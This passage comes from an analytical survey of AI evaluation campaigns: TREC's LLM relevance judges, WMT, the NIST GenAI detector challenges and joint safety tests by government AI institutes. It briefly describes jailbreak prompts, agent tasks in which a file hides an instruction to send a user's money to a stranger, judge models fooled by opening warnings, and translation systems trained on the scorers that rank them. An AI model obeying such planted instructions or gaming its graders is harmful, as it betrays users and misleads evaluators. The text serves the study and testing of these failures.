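TREC faces a similar choice. If a language model could decide which documents are relevant, NIST would save weeks of work on each track and could also get judgments for the documents that assessors now leave unread, which make up most of the collection. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites research in which model judgments ranked systems in nearly the same order as human judgments, with a Kendall's τ of 0.8 or more, and in which models generally did better than crowd workers.

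Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Forty systems make 780 pairs. If there are no ties and τ is 0.8, the two rankings agree on 702 pairs and disagree on 78. This much agreement is enough to separate strong systems from weak ones. But τ does not show which 78 pairs are reversed, and if many of them involve the leading systems, the winner may change.

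One research group used an automatic tool called UMBRELA to compare four procedures: a model judges alone, people judge alone, people judge passages that a model selects, and people refine a model's judgments. The group concluded that UMBRELA's judgments could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well each run performs.

*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) argues that using a model to assess relevance is circular. A model that assesses relevance does the same job as one that reorders search results, so a team can put the assessor, or something like it, inside its own system. The WaterlooClarke team did this deliberately, submitting runs whose final ranking came from a model's relevance judgments. On this view, close agreement with human assessors may mean only that the model is a very good search system, and using it to judge the others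 would favour whichever entrants resembled it most.

Soboroff makes the related objection that an answer key written by a model caps the scores of better systems. If a judge model labels 100 documents and gets 10 wrong, a perfect system agrees with it on 90 and scores 90%, while a copy of the judge, with the same mistakes, scores 100%. As search systems adopt the latest models, an answer key made by an older one will increasingly penalise them for correct answers.

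Defenders can reply that human assessors are expensive and inconsistent too. In TREC's 2026 track, people compared two systems from Zendel and colleagues, one built on an open model at about $0.52 per report and the other on a commercial model at about $2.82. Assessors preferred the cheaper system in the first batch, where they judged the reports as a whole, but the more expensive one in the second, where they had a list of nuggets to guide them. The topics also differed, so the guidelines may not explain all of the reversal, but the preferences people report depend on how the organiser asks.

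Results are also sensitive to the choice of judge model. When Zendel and colleagues tested a system against the organisers' baseline on 20 topics, its win rate was 17.5% with one version of GPT-5.6 as judge and 45% with another. Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) found in *Hy-MT3* that its translation judge's scores had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, compared with 15.6 across ten human annotators. This comparison favours the model, because one judge scoring repeatedly should be more consistent than ten different people, and a consistent judge can still be wrong.

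Relevance judgments can also be divided between models and people. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) proposes that models assist human assessors to varying degrees. *LLMs as Assessors* discusses letting a model make the decisions it is confident about and leaving the rest to people. This would save a good deal of work, but a confident model can still make the same mistakes as the system it is judging.

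WMT's results show why high average agreement between automatic scorers and people does not settle the dispute. In the official 2026 results, as reproduced by Tencent's team, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 as a judge on a measure of how well it orders pairs of systems, where 1 means full agreement with people. Even chrF, a simple count of matching character sequences, reached 0.890. Yet the 2025 automatic ranking put the wrong system first almost everywhere, because that system's developers had trained it on similar scorers. The use of automatic scorers to produce entries is spreading. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe an entry that generates many versions of each passage and has language models vote on which one to submit.

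An organiser can reasonably use a judge model to give quick feedback or screen out clearly weak entries. The final ranking needs human judgments on at least a sample of items, covering every leading system, and entrants should not know beforehand which items are in the sample. This matters more when teams want a certificate to show customers, because they have a stronger reason to tailor their entries to the judge model than teams that want to publish a paper.

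### One task, one year

Winning at WMT or TREC is good evidence that a system is better than the other entrants at the task the organisers set. It is weak evidence of how the system will do on other tasks, even within translation. Algharb, a specialised system built on a 14-billion-parameter model, came first in English-to-Chinese translation in 2025, ahead of all the large commercial models, but scored 3.2 out of 100 when translating into Egyptian Arabic.

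Entrants also know much about the test in advance. WMT published most details of its 2026 task in February, more than four months before the test, and recommended earlier test sets for practice. Cruz and Aji (2026) point out in *LLM Olympiad* that strong results in a shared task can therefore reflect engineering for a known target, and they propose an exam that keeps even the types of task secret. Teams can adapt further once the test data are released. Zendel and colleagues trained their search component on material their own systems had gathered while working on the official 2026 topics, though they did not see any of NIST's judgments.

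As with NIST's speaker evaluation, scores from different years are not directly comparable, and in 2025 WMT's organisers deliberately made the test harder. Scores from the same year may not be comparable either. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.7 into Czech and 90.3 into Ukrainian, but different annotators graded the two languages. Its results in 14 language pairs make it the best all-round translator among the systems that people judged in 2025, but they do not measure how well it summarises a contract or writes software.

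## NIST's generative-AI challenges

In NIST GenAI, which NIST launched in April 2024, one group of entrants produces much of the test material for another. In most other shared tasks the organisers prepare this material, and TREC's entrants influence it only through the documents they add to the pool. NIST GenAI's "generators" submit AI-generated text or images, and its "discriminators", or detectors, try to distinguish these from human work. NIST scores both groups, and both can improve their systems before the next round. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, call detection a cat-and-mouse game because generator developers can quickly counter each new detection method.

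NIST has an interest in both sides. Finding that nobody can distinguish an AI summary from a human one may help people decide how far to trust AI with summarizing. But a generator that fools detectors could also be useful to an adversary.

### How the 2024 text pilot worked

Each generator received a topic and about 25 news articles, and had to write a summary of at most 250 words without human help. The intended reader was an analyst who needed the summary to make a decision. Detectors received only the summaries and scored each one from 0 (human) to 1 (AI).

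To enter, people signed in through login.gov, the US government's login service, gave their country and institution, formed a team and chose a task. NIST could vet foreign entrants further. Every team signed an agreement on how it could use NIST's data. Generator teams also signed a data transfer agreement, because NIST would pass their summaries to the detector teams. NIST's *GenAI T2T Generators Specification* (2024) limited each team to one submission a day and forbade training on the test data. Teams could not train on NIST's public data either, which was a sensible rule because the articles came from an earlier NIST series on summarisation.

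After each upload, NIST's software rejected a generator's submission if a summary was too long or a topic was missing, and it required a detector's submission to contain a score between 0 and 1 for every summary. The software then screened the generators' summaries for offensive language and ran a baseline detector on them, which gave the teams an early indication of how they were doing. It compared the detectors' scores with the true labels, overall and separately for each generator submission, and posted the results on a public leaderboard.

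Generator teams had two rounds and detector teams had three. No generator team had submitted in time for the first detector round, so NIST produced the AI summaries itself with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The second detector round included summaries from the first generator round, and the third included summaries from the second generator round. Detector teams ran their systems on their own machines, so NIST had to trust them to follow the rules, as it did in its speaker evaluation.

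### AUC and the Brier score

NIST's main measure for detectors was the AUC, the "area under the curve". The curve in question plots the share of AI texts that a detector catches against the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area has a simple meaning. Pick one AI text and one human text at random:

AUC = P(the AI text has the higher score) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

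A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to give AI texts lower scores than human texts.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector gives every human text 0.6 and every AI text 0.9. Its AUC is 1, because every AI text scores higher than every human text. But a teacher who treats any score above 0.5 as proof of AI use would wrongly flag every human writer in the class. The teacher has no way of knowing that a threshold of 0.75 would separate the two groups perfectly.

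The Brier score measures how far the scores are from the right answers. NIST split it into two parts. If p is the detector's score for a text, then

BrierT = average of (1 − p)² over the AI texts

BrierN = average of p² over the human texts

In BrierT and BrierN, "T" stands for target and "N" for nontarget, and 0 is the best result for both. The full Brier score is λ × BrierT + (1 − λ) × BrierN, where λ is the share of texts that AI wrote. That share is seldom known, so analysts usually set λ to ½.

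In the teacher's case, BrierT is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and BrierN is 0.6² = 0.36. Their average is 0.185, which looks respectable because a detector that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. But BrierN alone is above 0.25, the level beyond which Iyer and colleagues consider a detector poorly calibrated. The full score also depends on λ. If only a tenth of the essays came from AI, it would be 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.325, worse than always answering 0.5.

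Under these measures, a generator can succeed by lowering a detector's AUC to about 0.5, where the detector does no better than chance. It can also succeed by pushing the AUC below 0.5 and BrierT towards 1, where the detector rates AI text as very likely to be human-written.

### Fewer teams, more submissions

*NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, the slides from NIST's workshop (Lee and Iyer, 2025), reports that the pilot attracted 172 registrants from 83 organisations. But only six teams entered generators and 11 entered detectors, with four teams doing both. Three of the six generator teams returned for the second generator round.

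| | Detector round 1 | Detector round 2 | Detector round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| AI summaries made by NIST | 64 | 160 | 288 |
| AI summaries from generator teams | 0 | 270 | 1,215 |
| Detector teams | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Detector submissions | 50 | 137 | 161 |
| Detector "win rate" | 52% | 56% | 76% |

NIST's own baseline was one of the 161 submissions in the third round. One company made 92 of the others, and two other teams made 58 between them. The growing number of submissions therefore reflects a few very active teams rather than wider interest. When a team submits 92 sets of scores for the same test, its best result is also likely to be partly luck.

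NIST does not explain why teams left, but Lee and Iyer say they would have liked more developers of leading models to take part. GPT-4 was in the pilot only because NIST itself ran the model.

### What the pilot found

Lee and Iyer counted a detector submission as beating a generator submission if its AUC was above 0.5 and its BrierT below 0.25. The win rate in the table is the share of such pairings that detectors won. It rose from 52% to 76%. Iyer and colleagues also found more AUC values close to 1 in each successive round, and conclude that detectors generally improved.

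They may be right, but the evidence is weak. Each round used a different test set, and teams dropped out between rounds. If the weaker teams left, the average would rise without any detector improving. The company with 92 submissions also accounts for more than half of the third-round pairings. According to Lee and Iyer's breakdown, 530 of the 1,683 summaries in the third test had also been in the second, so some teams had already seen them, though without the labels.

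The winning rule is also lenient because it doesn't take BrierN into account. A detector that gives human texts 0.6 and AI texts 0.9 would win every match while flagging every human text as AI-written. Lee and Iyer found that some entries were not "real" submissions, including one that scored every text 1. They planned to remove such entries before drawing conclusions from the data.

The results for individual teams are more informative than the averages. In the first round, one submission from a university team that NIST labels 6655b separated GPT-4's summaries from the human ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 and a BrierN of 0.051. In the third round, four of the same team's submissions gave AI summaries from two other teams scores of practically 0, resulting in an AUC of 0.31 and a BrierT of 1.000. A fifth submission had an AUC of 0.22 against another generator entry. The team may have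 changed its system between rounds, so these figures do not prove that the first detector would have failed on the later texts, but they show that a team's perfect score in one round is a poor guide to how well its next detector will perform.

Submission 397, a third-round entry from the most active company, allows a cleaner comparison because the detector and the human texts stay the same. The table compares its results on nine sets of summaries, all from one generator team.

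| Summaries from team 87a8c | AUC of detector 397 | BrierT | BrierN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven sets from the second generator round | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.0056 |
| Two sets from the first generator round | 0.497 | 1.000 | 0.0056 |

The figures fit a detector that scores almost every text 0 or 1 and wrongly flags one human text out of 180, since 1/180 is 0.0056. It caught every AI summary in the first seven sets and none in the other two. Only the generator team's summaries differed between sets, so the team's changes determined whether the detector caught them. Surprisingly, the summaries it missed were the team's earlier ones.

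In the first round, GPT-4's summaries were not clearly harder to detect than GPT-3.5's, as the detectors' AUC values did not differ significantly between the two models. The comparison was small, with 40 summaries from GPT-4 and 24 from GPT-3.5, which could not process the articles for four of the ten topics because they were too long.

Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot covered only summaries, which may have little in common with conversation, fiction or technical documentation. It also treated every text as either fully human or fully AI. Neither label fits an essay that a student writes and a chatbot then edits for grammar, which is perhaps the most common case for teachers. Lee and Iyer add that the results apply to real use only to the extent that the test texts resemble those people encounter there. Their slides give no margins of error, which NIST's later guidance on benchmark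 statistics could help to provide.

### Images and code in 2025

NIST announced an image challenge in March 2025. Its aim, according to Majurski (2025) in *NIST GenAI Challenge Announcement*, was to find out which models could deceive both the best detectors and people. Generators received short descriptions, such as a young man with glasses looking up at the sky, and could submit up to ten images for each. NIST's *GenAI Image Generators Specification* (2025) required one image per description to be generated from NIST's exact wording. For the others, the system could rewrite the prompt automatically and add up to two sample images. This design could help separate the effects of the model and the prompt, which the text pilot could not do.

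In its *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* (2025), NIST kept the AUC and the two Brier scores and also asked each detector team to put its best threshold in its file name. A user would then know whether to treat a score of 0.6 as a warning. There is no sign of a results report, and the publications NIST featured on its programme page in October 2026 were still the pilot's report and workshop slides.

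In the code challenge of 2025–26, which had no detectors, AI systems wrote unit tests, short programs that check whether another program works. NIST (2025) prepared 50 small problems in the programming language Python and wrote three programs for each: a correct one, one with a deliberate error, and one that fails to check its inputs. A good set of tests passes the correct program and fails the two faulty ones.

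NIST's simplest example is a function that adds two whole numbers and must report an error if either input is something else. The first faulty version returns x + 2y. A test that checks whether 2 and 3 make 5 catches this fault, because the program returns 8. The second faulty version adds whatever it receives. A test with "abc" and 5 misses this fault, because Python itself reports an error when a program tries to add text to a number. A test with "abc" and "def" catches it, because Python joins the two pieces of text without reporting an error.

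Each team had to submit tests written with NIST's fixed prompt and with at least one prompt of its own, and NIST scored the two sets separately. It reported the share of problems with correct tests, how many of those tests found the errors, and how much of the correct program they ran. The first round closed in September 2025 and the second in March 2026. For the second round, NIST rewrote specifications that had left the right output unclear for some unusual inputs, and raised the daily submission limit from one to ten.

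NIST planned to post preliminary scores on an online scoreboard after each round, but it had set no date for the closing workshop and does not appear to have published a written analysis. The scores would probably be of little use for judging today's leading models anyway, because no problem has more than two functions of 30 lines each, and NIST adapted some problems from two public benchmarks from 2021, which model developers have had years to train on.

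### The 2026 text challenge

NIST's second text challenge adds a third role, "prompters", who write two sets of instructions for the generators' systems. One set should produce accurate text, and the other should produce false or misleading text that the public would believe. NIST wants the misleading texts so that developers can train detectors to recognise them.

Detectors estimate how likely it is that AI wrote a text. They also predict its believability, the proportion of the general public that would believe its main message, whether or not it is true. NIST plans to check these predictions against the judgments of human readers.

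NIST has not settled what counts as a good prediction. Under its first plan, from September 2025, a detector succeeds if its predictions correlate well with what people believe. The revised plan, NIST (2026), instead rewards low believability scores for misleading content. If 80% of readers believe a false story, the first rule favours a prediction of 0.8 and the second favours one close to 0. The challenge's web page still listed the first rule in mid-2026.

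The submission process has improved since the pilot. Generator and detector teams now send NIST a container, a package with the software and everything it needs to run. NIST runs it on its own servers, normally without a network connection, and on test data the team never sees, so the team can't study the test texts by hand or adjust its system to them. Systems built on commercial models that NIST has approved can connect to those models, but only through connections that NIST controls.

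NIST invites researchers from around the world but accepts only models from US companies or institutions, citing "security and compliance reasons". It also excludes systems derived from foreign models. Teams cannot submit an unmodified commercial model and must add something substantial, such as further training or a search component. NIST runs some standard models itself for comparison.

The schedule has slipped repeatedly.

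| | Plan of September 2025 | Plan of February 2026 | Web page in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration opens | 15 October 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 9 March 2026 |
| Dry run | 28 January to 25 March 2026 | 25 May to 30 June 2026 | September to October 2026 |
| Evaluation | 22 April to 17 June 2026 | 27 July to 31 August and 28 September to 30 October 2026 | No date |

In October 2026 NIST still said that submissions for the dry run would open "soon", so the evaluation itself is at least half a year behind the first plan. NIST also listed a challenge on image watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify AI images, but had not yet published the rules. It described new image and audio challenges as "coming soon".

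### A score belongs to a pairing

Every result in the text and image challenges describes a detector's performance against a particular generator. Under NIST's rules for the image challenge, generator A succeeds against detector B if B has difficulty telling A's images from human ones. Lee and Iyer point out that the AUC also depends on which human texts are in the test, and the generator team does not control those.

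A generator combines a model with the people who used it, and NIST stated in the pilot's rules that its metrics evaluate "humans plus LLMs together as a system". If a team's summaries escape detection, the reason may be the model, a clever prompt or a program that edits the text afterwards. Prompters in the 2026 challenge may make it easier to separate these causes, since several could work with the same generator.

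A model's score would not measure quality even if it depended on the model alone. NIST's software compared the summaries with their source articles, but the published analysis uses only the AUC and Brier scores, and the pilot did not address whether the content was true. A generator could therefore succeed with an entirely wrong summary, and that success would not help a company choose a model to summarise its contracts.

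Certifying a detector would be more realistic, because a detector performs only one task. A certificate could require the detector to flag fewer than 1% of human news summaries and at least 95% of summaries from five named models, in specified versions, at a threshold of 0.5. The pilot was too small to support even that. If a detector flagged none of 180 human texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, since finding no errors in n independent texts is compatible with a rate of up to roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Supporting the 1% claim would take about 300 human texts without a false alarm. In practice, the certificate would no longer be adequate once people switched to a model outside the five it covered.

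NIST does not offer such a certificate. As in the speaker evaluation, its participation rules forbid teams from advertising their rankings or claiming its endorsement. Teams may publish their own results, but scientific publications must state the limitations of the test. These rules suit a research programme whose tasks and measures are still changing.

The fixed-prompt half of the code challenge is the part of NIST GenAI that comes closest to rating a model. Every team uses the same instructions, there is no opponent, and a program checks whether the answer is right. Organisers of a certifying campaign could reuse that format, but they would need much harder problems and a pass mark.

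## Joint tests by government AI institutes

In joint tests, several government AI institutes test the same model and compare their scores, whereas in the campaigns described so far one organiser tests many systems. Testing laboratories use similar interlaboratory comparisons to check one another. If LNE and Inria ever certify a model, buyers will want to know whether another competent laboratory would have reached the same result, and the joint tests provide some of the best public evidence on that.

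### The network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through an AI safety institute (a government body that studies and tests advanced AI) or a similar office. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) sets four priorities: research, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting the results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. The United States was the first chair, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024).

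Members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became the network's coordinator.

The network's name no longer includes the word "safety", and members give different reasons for taking part. The UK government emphasises public trust and expects people to be slow to adopt AI without it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the US aim as practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Governments with different aims can still use the same test method, but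 they may find it harder to agree on what to test and what to publish.

The network has published three joint exercises, each timed to coincide with a meeting. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the meetings as San Francisco in November 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Vancouver in July 2025.

### One model, three laboratories

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta had released for anyone to download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the exercise as a proof of concept. All three used two public benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage does not answer.

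Members knew that both benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. This mattered little because the institutes wanted to learn how to run a test together. An easy test may even help with that, since a low score is more likely to result from a mistake by the laboratory.

For GSM8K, each institute showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples, but their first scores differed by 6.5 percentage points.

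| Institute | First GSM8K score | After joint debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | No change reported |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | No change reported |

The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences in their results to output parsing and token limits. Parsing is the step in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the model writes, "She earns $18 a day, and this stays the same for all 7 days," a program that takes the last number will record 7 instead of 18 and mark a correct answer wrong. A token is a word or part of a word, and a token limit caps the length of the response. If the limit is too low, the response is cut off before the model reaches its answer.

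GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so Singapore's correction added about 83 right answers. The model itself had not changed.

### Chance or method?

The network did not publish a significance test for these gaps, but its figures are enough for a rough calculation. For 1,319 questions, the standard error of a single score comes to 0.61 points for the UK and 0.51 for the US. These match the published "±" figures, which the network does not define, so they are evidently single standard errors. For the gap between two independent scores, the standard errors combine as

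SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

| Scores compared | Gap | Combined standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK 94.8, US 96.4 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| Singapore at first 89.9, US 96.4 | 6.5 | 0.98 | 6.7 |
| Singapore corrected 96.2, US 96.4 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.3 |

If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap of two standard errors or more in about one in 20 comparisons, and a gap of nearly seven in fewer than one in a billion. Singapore's low first score was therefore due to method, as the debugging confirmed. By the same calculation, the gap between the UK and the US is borderline significant.

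But the calculation treats the institutes as if each had drawn its own questions. They all used the same ones, so an unusually hard set would have lowered every score together. A paired test suits this situation better. It ignores the questions on which two institutes got the same result, and asks whether the remaining questions favour one institute more than coin tosses would:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

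Here b is the number of questions the model got right only in the US test, and c is the number it got right only in the UK test. The published scores imply about 48 errors in the US test and 69 in the UK test, so b − c is 21. If the model got the same 38 questions wrong in both tests, then b = 31, c = 10 and z = 21/√41 ≈ 3.3, which is strong evidence of a difference in method. If the errors did not overlap at all, b would be 69, c 48 and z only 1.9.

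The network did not publish the overlap, but a model tends to fail on many of the same hard questions each time, so the gap between the UK and US scores probably also reflects differences in method. The gap is small, but it could decide whether a model is certified. If certification had required a measured score of at least 95%, Llama would have passed in the US laboratory and failed in the UK one.

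The final agreement between Singapore and the US is also weaker evidence than it looks. The institutes examined their code because their scores differed. If all three had made the same parsing error, they might never have noticed it. Once they had debugged the code together, their results were no longer independent. The network suggested, among other things, registering the method before the test and agreeing in advance on how to report negative results.

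### Three prompts for one reading test

On SQuAD 2.0 the institutes varied their prompts deliberately.

| Institute | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this benchmark | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

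F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

SQuAD calculates precision and recall by comparing the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer. Suppose a question asks why a bridge closed and the reference is "heavy winter rain". A model that answers with those three words gets an F1 of 100%. A model that answers "It closed because of heavy winter rain" also has a recall of 100%, but its precision is only 3/7 because four of its seven words are not in the reference. Its F1 is therefore 60%.

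Both answers are correct, so an instruction to copy the shortest phrase can raise the score without improving the model's reading comprehension. The US institute's 9.4-point lead over the UK institute may come partly from such instructions and partly from the step-by-step reasoning. The US institute changed both at once, so comparing the two scores doesn't show how much each contributed.

All three scores are valid. The UK's figure is closer to what a user would get with a plain request, and the US figure is closer to what the model can do with help. The network found it useful to report the range of scores across prompting strategies. A range describes the model better than any single figure, although it would be hard to use for a certificate with one pass mark.

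The US institute also ran MMMLU, a test of knowledge in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were in English for every language, which may have contributed to the gap. The network's next exercise focused on languages.

### Ten languages and a judge model

In the February 2025 exercise, the institutes tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The models were Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, and Google's Gemma 2, both of which anyone can download. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

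Members translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise, which covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts per language, though some languages had only part of it. It consisted of 251 jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.

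Singapore put the prompts to both models. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning relevant and not helpful to someone planning harm. Human reviewers with expertise in each language also judged the responses, and their verdict counted where they disagreed with the third model.

On average, people found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, though within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Results were worst for jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of them. For privacy, however, results in English were worse than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

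The judge model's reliability varied widely between languages.

| Language | Responses on which the judge model and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less each |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The effect on a model's score depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose the judge model disagrees with people on 19 responses out of 100. If it wrongly accepts ten and wrongly rejects nine, the acceptability rate is only one point too high. If it wrongly accepts all 19, the rate is 19 points too high, which is more than the average gap between the two models. In the most common error that Vij and colleagues found, the judge model accepted a response because it opened with a warning, even though the response went on to give the harmful information.

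In one example, a user has a lock of hair belonging to a named person and asks whether it can be used for a DNA test. The model mentions legal and ethical considerations but explains that the hair must include the root. The judge model accepted this response as factual, but the human reviewer rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

Reasonable people could disagree about that case, and human labels were not a perfect reference either. Most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Local law could also change the right answer. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as copyrighted, but Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so copying the poem was no longer illegal. The organiser of an international campaign would have to name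 a jurisdiction for such questions or leave them out.

The published results come from a single run in each language. The institutes had repeated the test three times in English and twice in Japanese, and judged the results consistent enough to rely on one run. Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary on the same prompts, but they do not reduce the uncertainty from using few prompts. With 100 prompts and an acceptability rate of 80%, the standard error is four percentage points, so small differences between languages within one category could easily be due to chance.

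The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a second part of the exercise, on cybersecurity. The UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a benchmark that France had developed. Japan and South Korea provided translations. This time the institutes agreed on their prompts before starting, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards.

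### Agents in nine languages

In July 2025, for the third exercise, the institutes moved on to testing agents, which are language models that can plan and use tools, such as an email account or a web browser, to carry out a task in several steps. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The languages were the same as before, except that Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay.

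Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe three kinds of task in Singapore's part:

- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent should refuse.
- A user makes an innocent request, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should ignore that instruction and finish the job.
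- A user makes an innocent request that is easy to handle badly. One file of posts for publication includes a password, which the agent should leave out.

Each agent attempted 156 tasks per language, using simulated tools so it could do no real damage. The larger agent passed about 46% on average and the smaller one about 23%. These rates are far below those in the February exercise, and the institutes cautiously suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots.

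The pass rate, however, reflects the agents' competence as well as their safety. An agent that could not operate the tools for an innocent task was counted as failing it, and in English such execution failures affected about 30% of innocent tasks. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Canada's team noticed that in Farsi the agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it because they had trouble with the translated tools. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. France's team recommended reporting each kind of task separately, since passing means something different in each.

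This time two judge models graded every attempt. According to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, they disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. Disagreement ranged across languages from 15% to 36% for one judge model and from 23% to 41% for the other, and was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judge models were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. If a judge model disagreed with people in 23% of cases and was too lenient every time, it would raise the smaller agent's pass rate from 23% to 46%.

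Agents are harder to grade than chatbots because the judge has to assess a series of actions. In some cases, an agent started on a harmful request, then stopped to ask for more details. Human graders failed it for starting, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished. One judge model identified that an agent had begun a harmful task but still classified the outcome as an outright refusal.

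The test design may also explain part of the increase in disagreement since February. The judge models had to decide whether each task was malicious before grading the agent, and some decided wrongly. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judge models considered the request innocent. France's team pointed out that the testers already knew which tasks were malicious, and it wrote an alternative prompt that didn't ask the judge models to decide. The institutes had also moved the judge models' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet to avoid influencing them. If the verdicts had influenced annotators in February, the earlier disagreement rates were too low.

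### Temperature, attempts and token limits

For the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two downloadable models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 mostly easier hacking tasks. The standard set-up was ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The institutes then changed one setting at a time to see its effect.

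Higher temperatures hurt E's performance but had little effect on F's. When the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, E tried more than twice as many different commands, but its average score fell by about 39%. (The report's closing findings and UK AISI's summary attribute the decline to F instead, which contradicts the detailed analysis.) The models probably differed because F's sampling was limited to the 64 most likely tokens at each step, while E's had no such limit. The same temperature therefore did not make their outputs equally random, which organisers of a campaign with common rules could easily overlook.

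The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were not much better than five. A single attempt would have been a poor guide, because on Intercode, E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 39 of the 79 tasks, and F did so on 45.

A campaign would also have to decide how to count such mixed results. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task at each attempt, its average score is 30%, but its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The average score is more relevant to a company that wants a dependable assistant, while the chance of at least one success is more relevant to someone worried about hackers, who can try again after a failure.

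Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, mostly by repeating itself, while F often ended its attempts early. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may make better use of a higher limit, and recommend testing several limits on a comparable model beforehand.

Changes to the prompts and tools made little difference. When the institutes removed an agent's tool for running Python programs, for example, the agent often ran them through the command line. The choice of benchmark had a much larger effect than any setting. These results show that not every difference in method matters, and an organiser has to find out by experiment which ones do. This is consistent with the 2024 result on SQuAD, where the institutes compared a basic prompt with one tuned for the benchmark.

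### Faults in the test environment

Some failures had little to do with the agents' abilities. In one Intercode task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". Another task required a file from the internet that the agent's virtual machine, the simulated computer it worked on, could not reach, so both agents failed in all ten attempts.

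A search of the Intercode records for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout" found signs of these faults in 13% of E's failures and 40% of F's. The method is crude because an agent may hit a fault, work around it and then fail for another reason. The institutes also say that the tasks remained solvable.

The faults could still have affected the ranking. In one set of standard runs, E succeeded in about 67.5% of Intercode attempts and F in about 56.5%. In the extreme case where every attempt with a fault would otherwise have succeeded, 13% of E's failures and 40% of F's would become successes. E's success rate would rise by about 4 points to roughly 72%, and F's by about 17 points to roughly 74%. The institutes did not make this calculation, and the true effect was probably much smaller, but an 11-point lead is not secure until someone has checked the failures.

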